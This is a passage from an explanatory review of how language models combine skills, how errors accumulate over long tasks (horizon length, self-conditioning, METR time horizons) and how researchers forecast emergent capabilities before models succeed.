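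Yuan and colleagues found that, with more attempts, the gap between the models shrank on problems with one or two string functions and grew on problems with more. With five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25 on roughly 1,000. They argue that earlier studies mostly tested problems the original model could already solve, so it had nothing new to learn from rewards. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap persisted at 512 attempts if the model had first learned the separate parts, but closed by 32 attempts if it had learned from mixed questions instead.

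No finite number of failed attempts can prove that the model's original ability was zero. Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to start from. Yuan and colleagues gave the model 16 attempts at each training problem and discarded problems on which all 16 failed or all 16 succeeded, so the model learned nothing from problems it never solved.

The two positions are easier to reconcile when looking at a single step, where one function's result passes to the next, instead of the whole problem. A hypothetical model might apply every function perfectly but get this step right only 5 per cent of the time.

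| Chance of a correct join | Success on two functions | Success on five functions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0006% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% |

If a model joins two functions correctly in 5 per cent of attempts, about 56 per cent of groups of 16 attempts at a pair contain a success, so training on pairs produces plenty of successes to reward. A problem with five functions needs four joins, and at the same rate 1,000 attempts per problem would solve only about 0.6 per cent of such problems. Training that makes correct joins common would therefore let the model usually solve problems it had almost never solved. By amplifying something the model occasionally did, training would create an ability the model lacked in practice. Kong and colleagues prove a general version of the first half of this argument, showing that a step becomes more common among rewarded attempts if the model sometimes takes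 it and succeeds more often when it does.

This account may also explain why some studies find that rewards can't teach a model to combine skills without earlier training on combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve several small algebra problems in a row, using each result in the next. Rewards greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts when fine-tuning included two-part chains, but did not improve it when fine-tuning included no chains, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One difference is that Yuan and colleagues rewarded pairs, which a model is much more likely to solve by chance than chains of three to five parts. Their Llama model had also been trained on a lot of ordinary text and code, which probably included nested functions.

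*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that rewards maintained the model's ability to combine skills but did not extend it. Qwen3 8B could not do the task before fine-tuning, and what it learned depended on the examples. When all the example combinations could be reduced to something simpler, the model failed on all 64 attempts, which would leave no successes to reward.

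Many attempts with one prompt also can't rule out a hidden ability that a different prompt would reveal. In the first stage of training, Yuan and colleagues used only single-function problems, and afterwards more than half of the model's answers to nested problems ignored the nesting. The model may have learned to look for just one function, and the rewards may have removed that habit. Telling the model to apply the inner function first and write down the result would test this. Their imitation experiment is some evidence against this explanation. Training on correct answers to pairs should also have weakened the habit, but accuracy on new pairs reached only 15 per cent.

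Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues controlled what Llama and Qwen had been trained on before the experiments. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, avoid this problem by using an artificial task, rewriting strings by rules, for which they know the full distribution of the pretraining data. They conclude that training with rewards can build new strategies out of simpler skills.

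## Long chains of steps and the accumulation of errors

A model that has learned to join steps can still fail a long task, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Many composed tasks, such as adding a long column of numbers, repeat a few operations. For these tasks, researchers can measure a model's horizon length, the number of steps it can complete in a row at a stated success rate.

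Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the horizon length from the product rule. They assume that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of completing H steps is then pᴴ. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

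| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent takes the 50 per cent horizon from 34 steps to 69. The next doubling needs only half a percentage point, and the one after that a quarter. A developer who tests only single steps would see shrinking gains while the length of task the model can complete keeps doubling. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can create this illusion of slowing progress.

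The same formula implies that a model can complete only much shorter tasks when high reliability is required. A model with a step accuracy of 99 per cent completes a 69-step task about half the time, but a task that it must complete 99 per cent of the time can be only one step long.

### A task that requires only execution

A model can fail a long task because it chooses a bad plan, lacks some knowledge, or makes a slip while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which only slips can cause failure. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total without writing any steps. If the total is 60 and "brain" has the value −45, the right answer is 15.

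The researchers scored the answers in two ways. Turn accuracy measures whether the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy counts a run as successful only if the model has made no mistake so far.

They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with constant accuracy per turn would fail that often only if its accuracy were about 95.5 per cent or lower. The measured accuracy per turn, however, fell as the runs went on.

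Larger models lasted for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge beyond the dictionary in the prompt. The researchers suggest that larger models may contain several internal mechanisms for the same operation, with errors that partly cancel out. But taking a majority vote over several answers from a smaller model helped much less than using a larger model.

When tested on each part separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. The models therefore had both sub-skills but lost accuracy when they had to combine them while tracking a changing total.

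Written reasoning made a very large difference. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the most words each could add correctly in a single turn at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written steps, none of the models tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, managed more than six. The researchers then tested models trained to reason at length before they answer.

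| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column comes from the horizon formula with s = 0.8. It is useful only for comparing the models, since a model that reasons in writing can notice and correct its own mistakes. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have released stronger ones since. To save money, the researchers ran each frontier model only 20 to 50 times per setting, so the exact step counts are uncertain, but the gap between the first model and the last is too wide to be due to chance.

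A network could in principle learn to add a whole list in one pass, because the order of the additions doesn't matter. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which computer scientists believe a network of fixed depth can't shorten this way. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written steps, but could handle much longer chains when they used them.

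### Earlier errors in view

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone lowers their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Since language models learn to continue text, the most natural continuation of a conversation full of wrong totals is another wrong total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse after one with errors.

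Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue a pattern, or because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works through each new turn afresh. The experiment doesn't show which matters. Deleting old turns also helped a model without reasoning, but this works only for tasks in which the latest total contains everything the model needs. Telling models to check their previous totals was less successful. It helped Gemma models at first, but the checks then used up the space available for the conversation. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

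Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published failures of agents, language models that use tools such as a browser over many steps. They judged that about 20, 33 and 48 per cent of the failures on three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, because whether a step in a realistic task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

### When steps are not independent

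Self-conditioning violates the assumption that steps are independent, but its effect on the final result depends on what counts as success. Suppose a model gets the first of two steps right 90 per cent of the time. It gets the second right 90 per cent of the time after a correct first step, but only 50 per cent of the time after an error. If success requires both steps to be right, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The 50 per cent figure doesn't affect this result, because a run with an error in the first step has already failed.

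The average accuracy on the second step, however, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86 per cent. If only the second result matters, perhaps because someone can fix the first later, self-conditioning lowers success from 90 to 86 per cent. Errors that cause more errors therefore reduce success on tasks that can still succeed after an early mistake. They can't explain why task accuracy fell in the running-total experiment, where a single mistake ends the count. It must have fallen because the models became less accurate even when all their earlier answers were right.

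The example also shows what happens to someone who measures the two steps separately and multiplies. The product of the averages is 0.9 × 0.86, or 77 per cent, which is lower than the true 81 per cent. For any two steps,

P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right) + covariance

where the covariance is positive if the two steps tend to succeed or fail together. With 90 per cent accuracy on each step, the chance is 81 per cent if errors are independent and 90 per cent if they always coincide. For fixed step accuracies, positively correlated errors therefore make a flawless run more likely.

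Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, claim the opposite. They argue that positive correlation makes success on long tasks much less likely than the product rule predicts, and they give an upper limit on the chance that all T steps succeed:

P(all right) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

Here ε is the error rate per step and ρε² is the covariance between the errors in two steps. The limit fails in the simplest case, a chain of two steps. If the error rate is 10 per cent and the errors always coincide, the covariance is 0.09 and the limit is exp(−0.29), or about 75 per cent, but the true chance of getting both steps right is 90 per cent. Khanal and colleagues correctly show that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. But if the average number of errors stays the same, this extra variation means that some runs contain many errors and more runs contain none.

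They also measured success directly, without relying on this formula, by running ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. Average success fell from 76 per cent on the shortest tasks to 52 per cent on the longest. To show that success falls faster than the product rule predicts, they treated a task in the second-longest group as equivalent to four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 per cent of short tasks, so the rule predicts 0.758⁴, or 33 per cent, for the longer ones, but the model succeeded on only 22 per cent.

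The same calculation gives the opposite result across all ten models. Eight of them did better on that group than the rule predicts, some slightly and some by a lot. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 63 per cent against a prediction of 30. The factor of four is also a guess, because the tasks in this group take a person at least six times as long as the short ones.

Khanal and colleagues also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1 per cent of runs on the shortest tasks and in 25 per cent on the longest. They read this as a sign that errors make further errors more likely. But these failures happen before most of the chain has begun, so a simpler explanation is that the first part of a long task is itself harder.

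### Recovery from errors

The horizon formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, but an agent that breaks a program can often run it, see the error message and fix it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) model recovery with three states, in which a run is clean, contaminated by a correctable error, or beyond repair. At each step in their example, a clean run has a 3 per cent chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5 per cent chance of failing for good. The result then depends heavily on how often the agent repairs errors.

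| Chance of repairing an error at each step | Runs not beyond repair after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 77% |

If an agent made an error on 3 per cent of steps and every error were fatal, only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of its runs would survive 100 steps. An agent with the same error rate can be fairly dependable over 100 steps if it detects its errors quickly, so improving step accuracy isn't the only way to lengthen the horizon.

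Real agents do not always notice their errors. Wang and colleagues had Claude, a language model, read the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the error that led to the failure entered 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of the runs, but no response removed the error.

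These percentages are weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because the sample was limited by design to failures and so excludes runs in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. Comparing steps within the same records also can't show whether one error causes the next. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a system that writes code, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time overall but 57.2 per cent of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the model, or the file may have been hard to edit from the start. Only experiments like the one with rewritten conversations can separate these explanations, because the researchers decide where the errors go.

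### Failure per minute of human work

Few realistic tasks have a known number of steps, so METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Most of its tasks involve software. METR fits a curve of an agent's success rate against this time and reports where the curve crosses 50 per cent, which it calls the 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of an hour means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the agent takes.

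Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, in the way that a radioactive substance decays. With a 50 per cent horizon of h, the success rate on a task of length t is

P = 2^(−t/h)

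Setting P to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × h. An agent should therefore have an 80 per cent chance of completing a task about a third as long as its 50 per cent horizon. The horizon formula for steps gives the same ratio, because both formulas assume a constant rate of failure.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, did not fit this prediction. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. With a constant failure rate, the 80 per cent horizon would have been about 93 minutes. So the model was much less reliable on short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest.

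Ord has since withdrawn the assumption. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

P = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The constant λ sets the length scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about 0.15 times the 50 per cent horizon. Opus 4.5's ratio is lower and would require a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. Ord finds this puzzling and notes that the data for any single model are noisy.

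A failure rate that fell during a task would help on long tasks, because an agent that survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But the same success curve can appear when the rate is constant within each task and some tasks are harder than others. In an invented example, an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks at every length and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate drops to 80 per cent at 22 minutes and to 50 per cent at about 2 hours 50 minutes, a ratio of 0.13. At 22 minutes, the agent already fails many of the hard tasks. At two hours it fails almost all of them, and its success on the easy tasks keeps the average near 50 per cent.

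Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general. If the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can exactly reproduce the type of curve METR fits, and so can tasks in which the failure rate rises. Opus 4.5's ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is 0.09, so it is not evidence that the model becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

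Repeated runs of the same task can help to tell the explanations apart. If a task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two one-hour runs both succeed should equal the chance that a single two-hour run succeeds. This is true of every such task, easy or hard, so it is true of any mixture of them. If the failure rate falls during a task, two one-hour runs are riskier than one two-hour run, because both include the beginning, when failure is most likely. If the rate rises, the two shorter runs are less risky.

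Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs, from an older set of 170 tasks and a newer one of 228. The data did not clearly show a falling failure rate for any model. In the older set, they pointed to a rising rate for all five strongest models, including Opus 4.5. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the times people take to complete the tasks. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

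The test assumes that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task. If long tasks contain harder steps, success will fall faster than human completion time grows, and the test will show a rising failure rate even though no agent gets worse as it works. Zhao points out that settling this requires testing the same task at several lengths.

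### A few hard steps

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way, by adding necessary steps to a task or joining several tasks into one. They measured a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so a short task does not count as long just because an agent tries the same action 50 times. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

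The task length at which agents failed differed greatly between these settings. An agent controlling a robot might move one block reliably but fail completely when it had to make three moves in order, while agents on websites could manage similar numbers of steps. As tasks got longer, bad plans and forgotten instructions made up more of the failures. Longer tasks therefore required abilities that short ones hardly tested, and step accuracy measured on short tasks can't account for those abilities.

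A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, shows how much can depend on whether steps are equally hard. In the test, models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

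Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

p + p² + p³ + … + p³²

This sum equals 16 when p is about 0.953, which makes the chance of completing all 32 steps p³², or about 22 per cent. On this assumption, Opus 4.6 should have finished roughly one attempt in five, yet no model before Mythos Preview finished. Ten attempts at those odds would all fail about 9 per cent of the time, so bad luck is a possible explanation.

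The result is easier to explain if some steps are harder than others. A model that always completes the first 16 steps and never completes the seventeenth also averages 16, but it can never finish. Opus 4.6 may have been somewhere between these extremes, with one or two steps that it rarely got past. A limit on time or computation could have a similar effect by stopping attempts that were still making progress.

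The explanations also differ in how much Mythos Preview must have improved. If the steps are equally difficult, a completion rate of 30 per cent requires a step accuracy of 96.3 per cent, only one percentage point more than Opus 4.6 would have needed to reach its average. If one step was the obstacle, the newer model may have gained a single ability that the older one lacked. Three successes in ten attempts are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, since they are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. It would be more informative to know where each attempt stopped. With equally difficult steps, the stopping points would be spread along the whole chain, with slightly more near the start, whereas with one hard step most of them would be at that step.

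## Predicting when a model will succeed at a composed task

A model that scores zero on a composed task may be close to succeeding or far from it. Developers and safety evaluators want to know which, preferably before the model or a larger successor succeeds. Researchers have tested several forecasting methods. Liu and colleagues' prediction from task representations can't be used on a model that scores zero, because it needs prompts that the model already answers correctly.

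### Multiplying the success rates of the steps

The simplest forecast uses the product rule, which multiplies the model's measured success rates on the individual steps. For a task with 20 equally difficult steps, small differences in step accuracy greatly change the forecast.

| Step accuracy | Predicted success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 93% | 23% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |

Measurement errors of two percentage points are hard to avoid. If a model passes 95 of 100 trials, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 88.8 to 97.8 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), which gives forecasts for the composed task from 9 to 64 per cent. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, an evaluator can't judge from a pass rate alone how precisely they know the true rate. Measuring an accuracy of 95 per cent to within two points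 takes about 450 trials.

The product rule uses each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, so an evaluator should test each step with the earlier ones already complete. For example, a test of the fifth step of a programming task should start with the files that four correct steps would produce. A separate exercise on the same skill might use easier inputs than the task does.

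Phuong and colleagues (2024) used this method to test two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on tasks related to self-proliferation, an AI system's ability to spread by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines one of these tasks, which had four stages. Each model made ten attempts at each stage, starting from a prepared state, and failed all of them. Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one attempt at the whole task would succeed. The same kind of calculation would have given a limit of about 9 per cent after forty failed attempts at the whole task.

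The lower limit is valid only if the prepared states resemble those the model would reach by itself. A prepared state may be tidier than one the model produces, which would make the forecast too high. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that estimates from separate stages can also understate success on the whole task. One possible reason is that a model working from the start can find a way to avoid a stage it would fail.

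Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps overestimates success on the whole task, often by a wide margin, when the model can't link the steps. Karmim and colleagues' model, for example, had learned nearly all the single facts but failed almost every two-fact question. An evaluator can partly correct for this by also testing pairs of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and each link with probability l, a pair succeeds with probability p²l and a chain of three with probability p³l². The probability for three steps is therefore the square of the probability for a pair, divided by p.

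This correction would still have overestimated success on Yuan and colleagues' string functions. The model they rewarded for solving pairs solved 64 per cent of new pairs. Since p can't be more than 1, the formula predicts at least 41 per cent on chains of three functions, but the model solved 27 per cent. Chains of three must have been harder in some way that the results on pairs did not show.

### Counting rare successes

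Testing the whole task directly avoids these assumptions, but a small test can easily miss a rare success. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such tests would show no success. An evaluator needs about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PassUntil, a method that keeps sampling answers to a question until the model has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice. The estimated success rate is r/K, where r is the number of successes and K is the number of attempts. To limit computation, sampling stops at a maximum such as 100,000 attempts.

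When r is 1, this estimate is too high on average, because an early lucky success raises it a lot. With a true rate of 1 per cent, the average estimate is about 4.7 per cent. Waiting for a second success lowers that average to about 1.9 per cent. The estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased but requires at least two successes.

To forecast the success rate of a larger model, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power of model size N. The probabilities of the tokens multiply, so the success rate is

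P = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. If researchers plot log(−log P) against log N, they should get a straight line, which they can fit to small models and extend to larger ones. In the following invented example, α is 0.3, so each tenfold increase in size halves −log P.

| Relative model size | −log P | Success rate | Expected successes on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
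| 1 | 11.5 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 5.6% | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 23% | 23 |

Both smaller models would probably score zero on an ordinary test with one attempt per question, although the second is about 300 times as likely to succeed as the first.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text. They fitted curves to the results of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. The tests were HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and two sets of questions. In one set the model works out a date, and in the other it names a film from a row of emoji.

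| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average over all questions | Forecast from separate curves for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Films from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The researchers emphasise the first forecast in the last column, which was off by 0.05 per cent of the true value, but the emoji forecast in the same column was off by 19 per cent. For questions with too few successes to fit a curve, they also used the model's loss on the correct answer. All these forecasts extrapolate only a short way, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.6 times as much computation to train.

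PassUntil doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because successes from guessing hide any small improvement. It also gives no estimate when a model never succeeds. Hu and colleagues had this problem on three of eight further tasks, in which models had to infer an unusual pattern from examples. Some of the smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts. On the other five tasks, success rose faster with size than the formula allows, so a line fitted to the smaller models would have underestimated the success rates of the larger ones.

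Hu and colleagues prove that multiplying steps can't cause this acceleration if each step individually follows the formula. The curve then bends the other way, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest step later limits performance on the whole task. A forecast from small models would therefore be too optimistic. The proof doesn't cover a step that itself accelerates, such as a link that small models almost entirely lack.

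The researchers suggest that the acceleration occurs because a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, only one of which has to work. A curve that assumed two mechanisms fitted the results better, but it also had twice as many adjustable constants, and the researchers acknowledge that their test of the idea was superficial.

### Fine-tuning weaker models on the task

A model that never succeeds at a task with ordinary prompts may succeed after fine-tuning. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on a task let weaker models do better than guessing, and that using more fine-tuning examples let even weaker models do so. The paper measured this shift at several amounts of data, then extrapolated to predict how capable a model must be to beat guessing with an ordinary prompt containing only a few examples.

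They model accuracy as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the guessing level, and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, which they call the point of emergence. A sets how fast accuracy rises after that. The point of emergence depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit all the constants together and then set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. For instance, models might start to improve at a loss of 2.10 after 6,400 fine-tuning examples and at 2.00 after 400. If α is 1, every sixteenfold cut in the data lowers the point of emergence by 0.10. A model that sees about six examples in a prompt should then start to improve at a loss of 1.85.

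Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and checked the forecasts on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the loss at which they predicted emergence was within 0.1 of the loss at which it occurred. They then left out the later checkpoints to find how early they could make a forecast that accurate.

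| Benchmark | Extra training computation before emergence, at the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, a forecast from a slightly later starting point narrowly failed, which makes the 3.9 figure less reliable. Snell and colleagues contrast these distances with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which extended to about 1,000 times as much compute but covered only tasks on which smaller models had already begun to improve.

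A tolerance of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which every LLaMA 2 model scored below 0.2 per cent. They predicted that emergence would come at a loss 0.15 lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this against.

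The method fails if fine-tuning doesn't improve the weaker models, because there is then no shift to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues warn that this may happen when a task requires many different skills together. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning failed in this way on two-hop questions about invented facts when models could not write out the steps. The method worked on GSM8K's multi-step problems, but models solve those by writing out their reasoning. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up learning that would have come later.

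### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

Even a model that can't solve a problem may recognise parts of a correct solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models solutions written by stronger models and recorded what each model predicted at every token. They used ten measures, such as the probability the model gave to the expert's token and whether that token was among its first five guesses. They combined these with eight ways of weighting the tokens, to make 80 scores of the form

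score = (m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where m is the measure at each token and w is the token's weight. One of the scores counts how often the model's first guess matches the expert's token and gives rare tokens more weight. If a model matches two common tokens with weights of 0.2 and misses a rare one with a weight of 0.9, it scores 0.4 / 1.3, or 31 per cent. Without weights it would score 67 per cent.

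Patel and colleagues tested the forecasts on checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. They fitted a curve linking a score to accuracy over the first 80,000 training steps and used it to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. On ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on the amount of computation.

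The average doesn't show how much the results varied between benchmarks. The new score was the best predictor on five of the ten. Patel and colleagues describe it as comparable on the others, but on one set of easy science questions it was off by 4.9 points, while the loss forecast was off by 0.1. On another set it was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from computation was almost exact. No single score worked best on every benchmark, so the researchers chose one for each based on the early part of training.

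Forecasting also requires predicting the future value of the score itself. Patel and colleagues tested this separately on six harder reasoning benchmarks, where the scores followed smooth curves. They predicted scores at about four times the training computation with an average error of 3 per cent of the score's range. They have not shown that they can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems, and they did not test agents.

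The method's advantage for composed tasks is that the model is given the expert's correct earlier steps at every token, so the score measures each step with the previous ones completed, as the product rule requires. Its weakness is that the score averages over tokens instead of multiplying. If a model predicts 999 tokens of a solution well but has almost no chance of producing the one that joins two results, its average barely falls, although it would almost never write the solution by itself. Weighting the tokens helps only if that one gets a very large weight.

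### Watching for a component that forms first

An ability may also depend on a component that researchers can detect inside the network before the ability appears. In Pythia models, for example, a helper head that records the previous token forms before the models can copy. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used this head to predict when copying would appear.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The forecasting rule predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the helper head's score reached 0.10. Howe set this interval using half of the runs, and copying appeared within it in all 15 of the others. The rule therefore narrowed the forecast from a range of 1,750 steps to one of 300. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but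 typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new runs. It was correct in all ten runs of a wider network trained on text with less repetition, and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. To check for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The helper head produced no false alarms in these networks.

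The simple rule failed in a language that Howe designed to defeat it. In this language, the previous token helped to predict the next one even when nothing repeated, so the helper head was useful even without copying. In ten runs where copying could not develop, the rule predicted every time that it would. A part can therefore be present because it helps with another task, even if the model is not about to learn the whole task.

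Howe fixed this by requiring a second signal at the same checkpoint, a small early improvement in copying itself. The combined rule gave no false alarms in those ten runs, and in ten runs of the same language where copying did develop, it typically gave 1,900 steps of warning. The appropriate version of the rule gave no false alarms in all 33 runs where copying could not develop, but 33 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent.

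The fixed interval also failed when Howe changed how fast the networks learned. Halving the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples per training step) more than doubled the delay between the helper head and copying. The ratio of the copying step to the alarm step was steadier, at about 1.19. Howe therefore replaced the fixed interval with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 6,000 predicts copying between steps 6,660 and 8,160. This rule was correct in all five runs of a further test at a new learning rate.

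Beyond these small networks, the helper head also formed before copying in two generations of OLMo. But all five Pythia models that Howe examined learned to copy at about the same number of training tokens, so we can't tell from them whether the method predicts differences between individual runs.

Applying the method to a frontier model would be much harder. Researchers know which component precedes copying, but not what precedes most of the abilities that concern safety evaluators. A developer usually trains one frontier model at a time, not 30 copies with different seeds, and has no matching runs in which the ability could not develop. In networks that grok, Howe also tried a signal that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. It seemed to give a warning 34,200 steps ahead, but in a planned repeat it raised false alarms and turned out to respond mostly to changes the experimenter had made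 to training.

### Why trends on tasks are unreliable

Several of these methods assume that performance follows a regular curve as models grow or train for longer. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* by checking whether accuracy on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple exponential function of the loss. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly enough to fit this function. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

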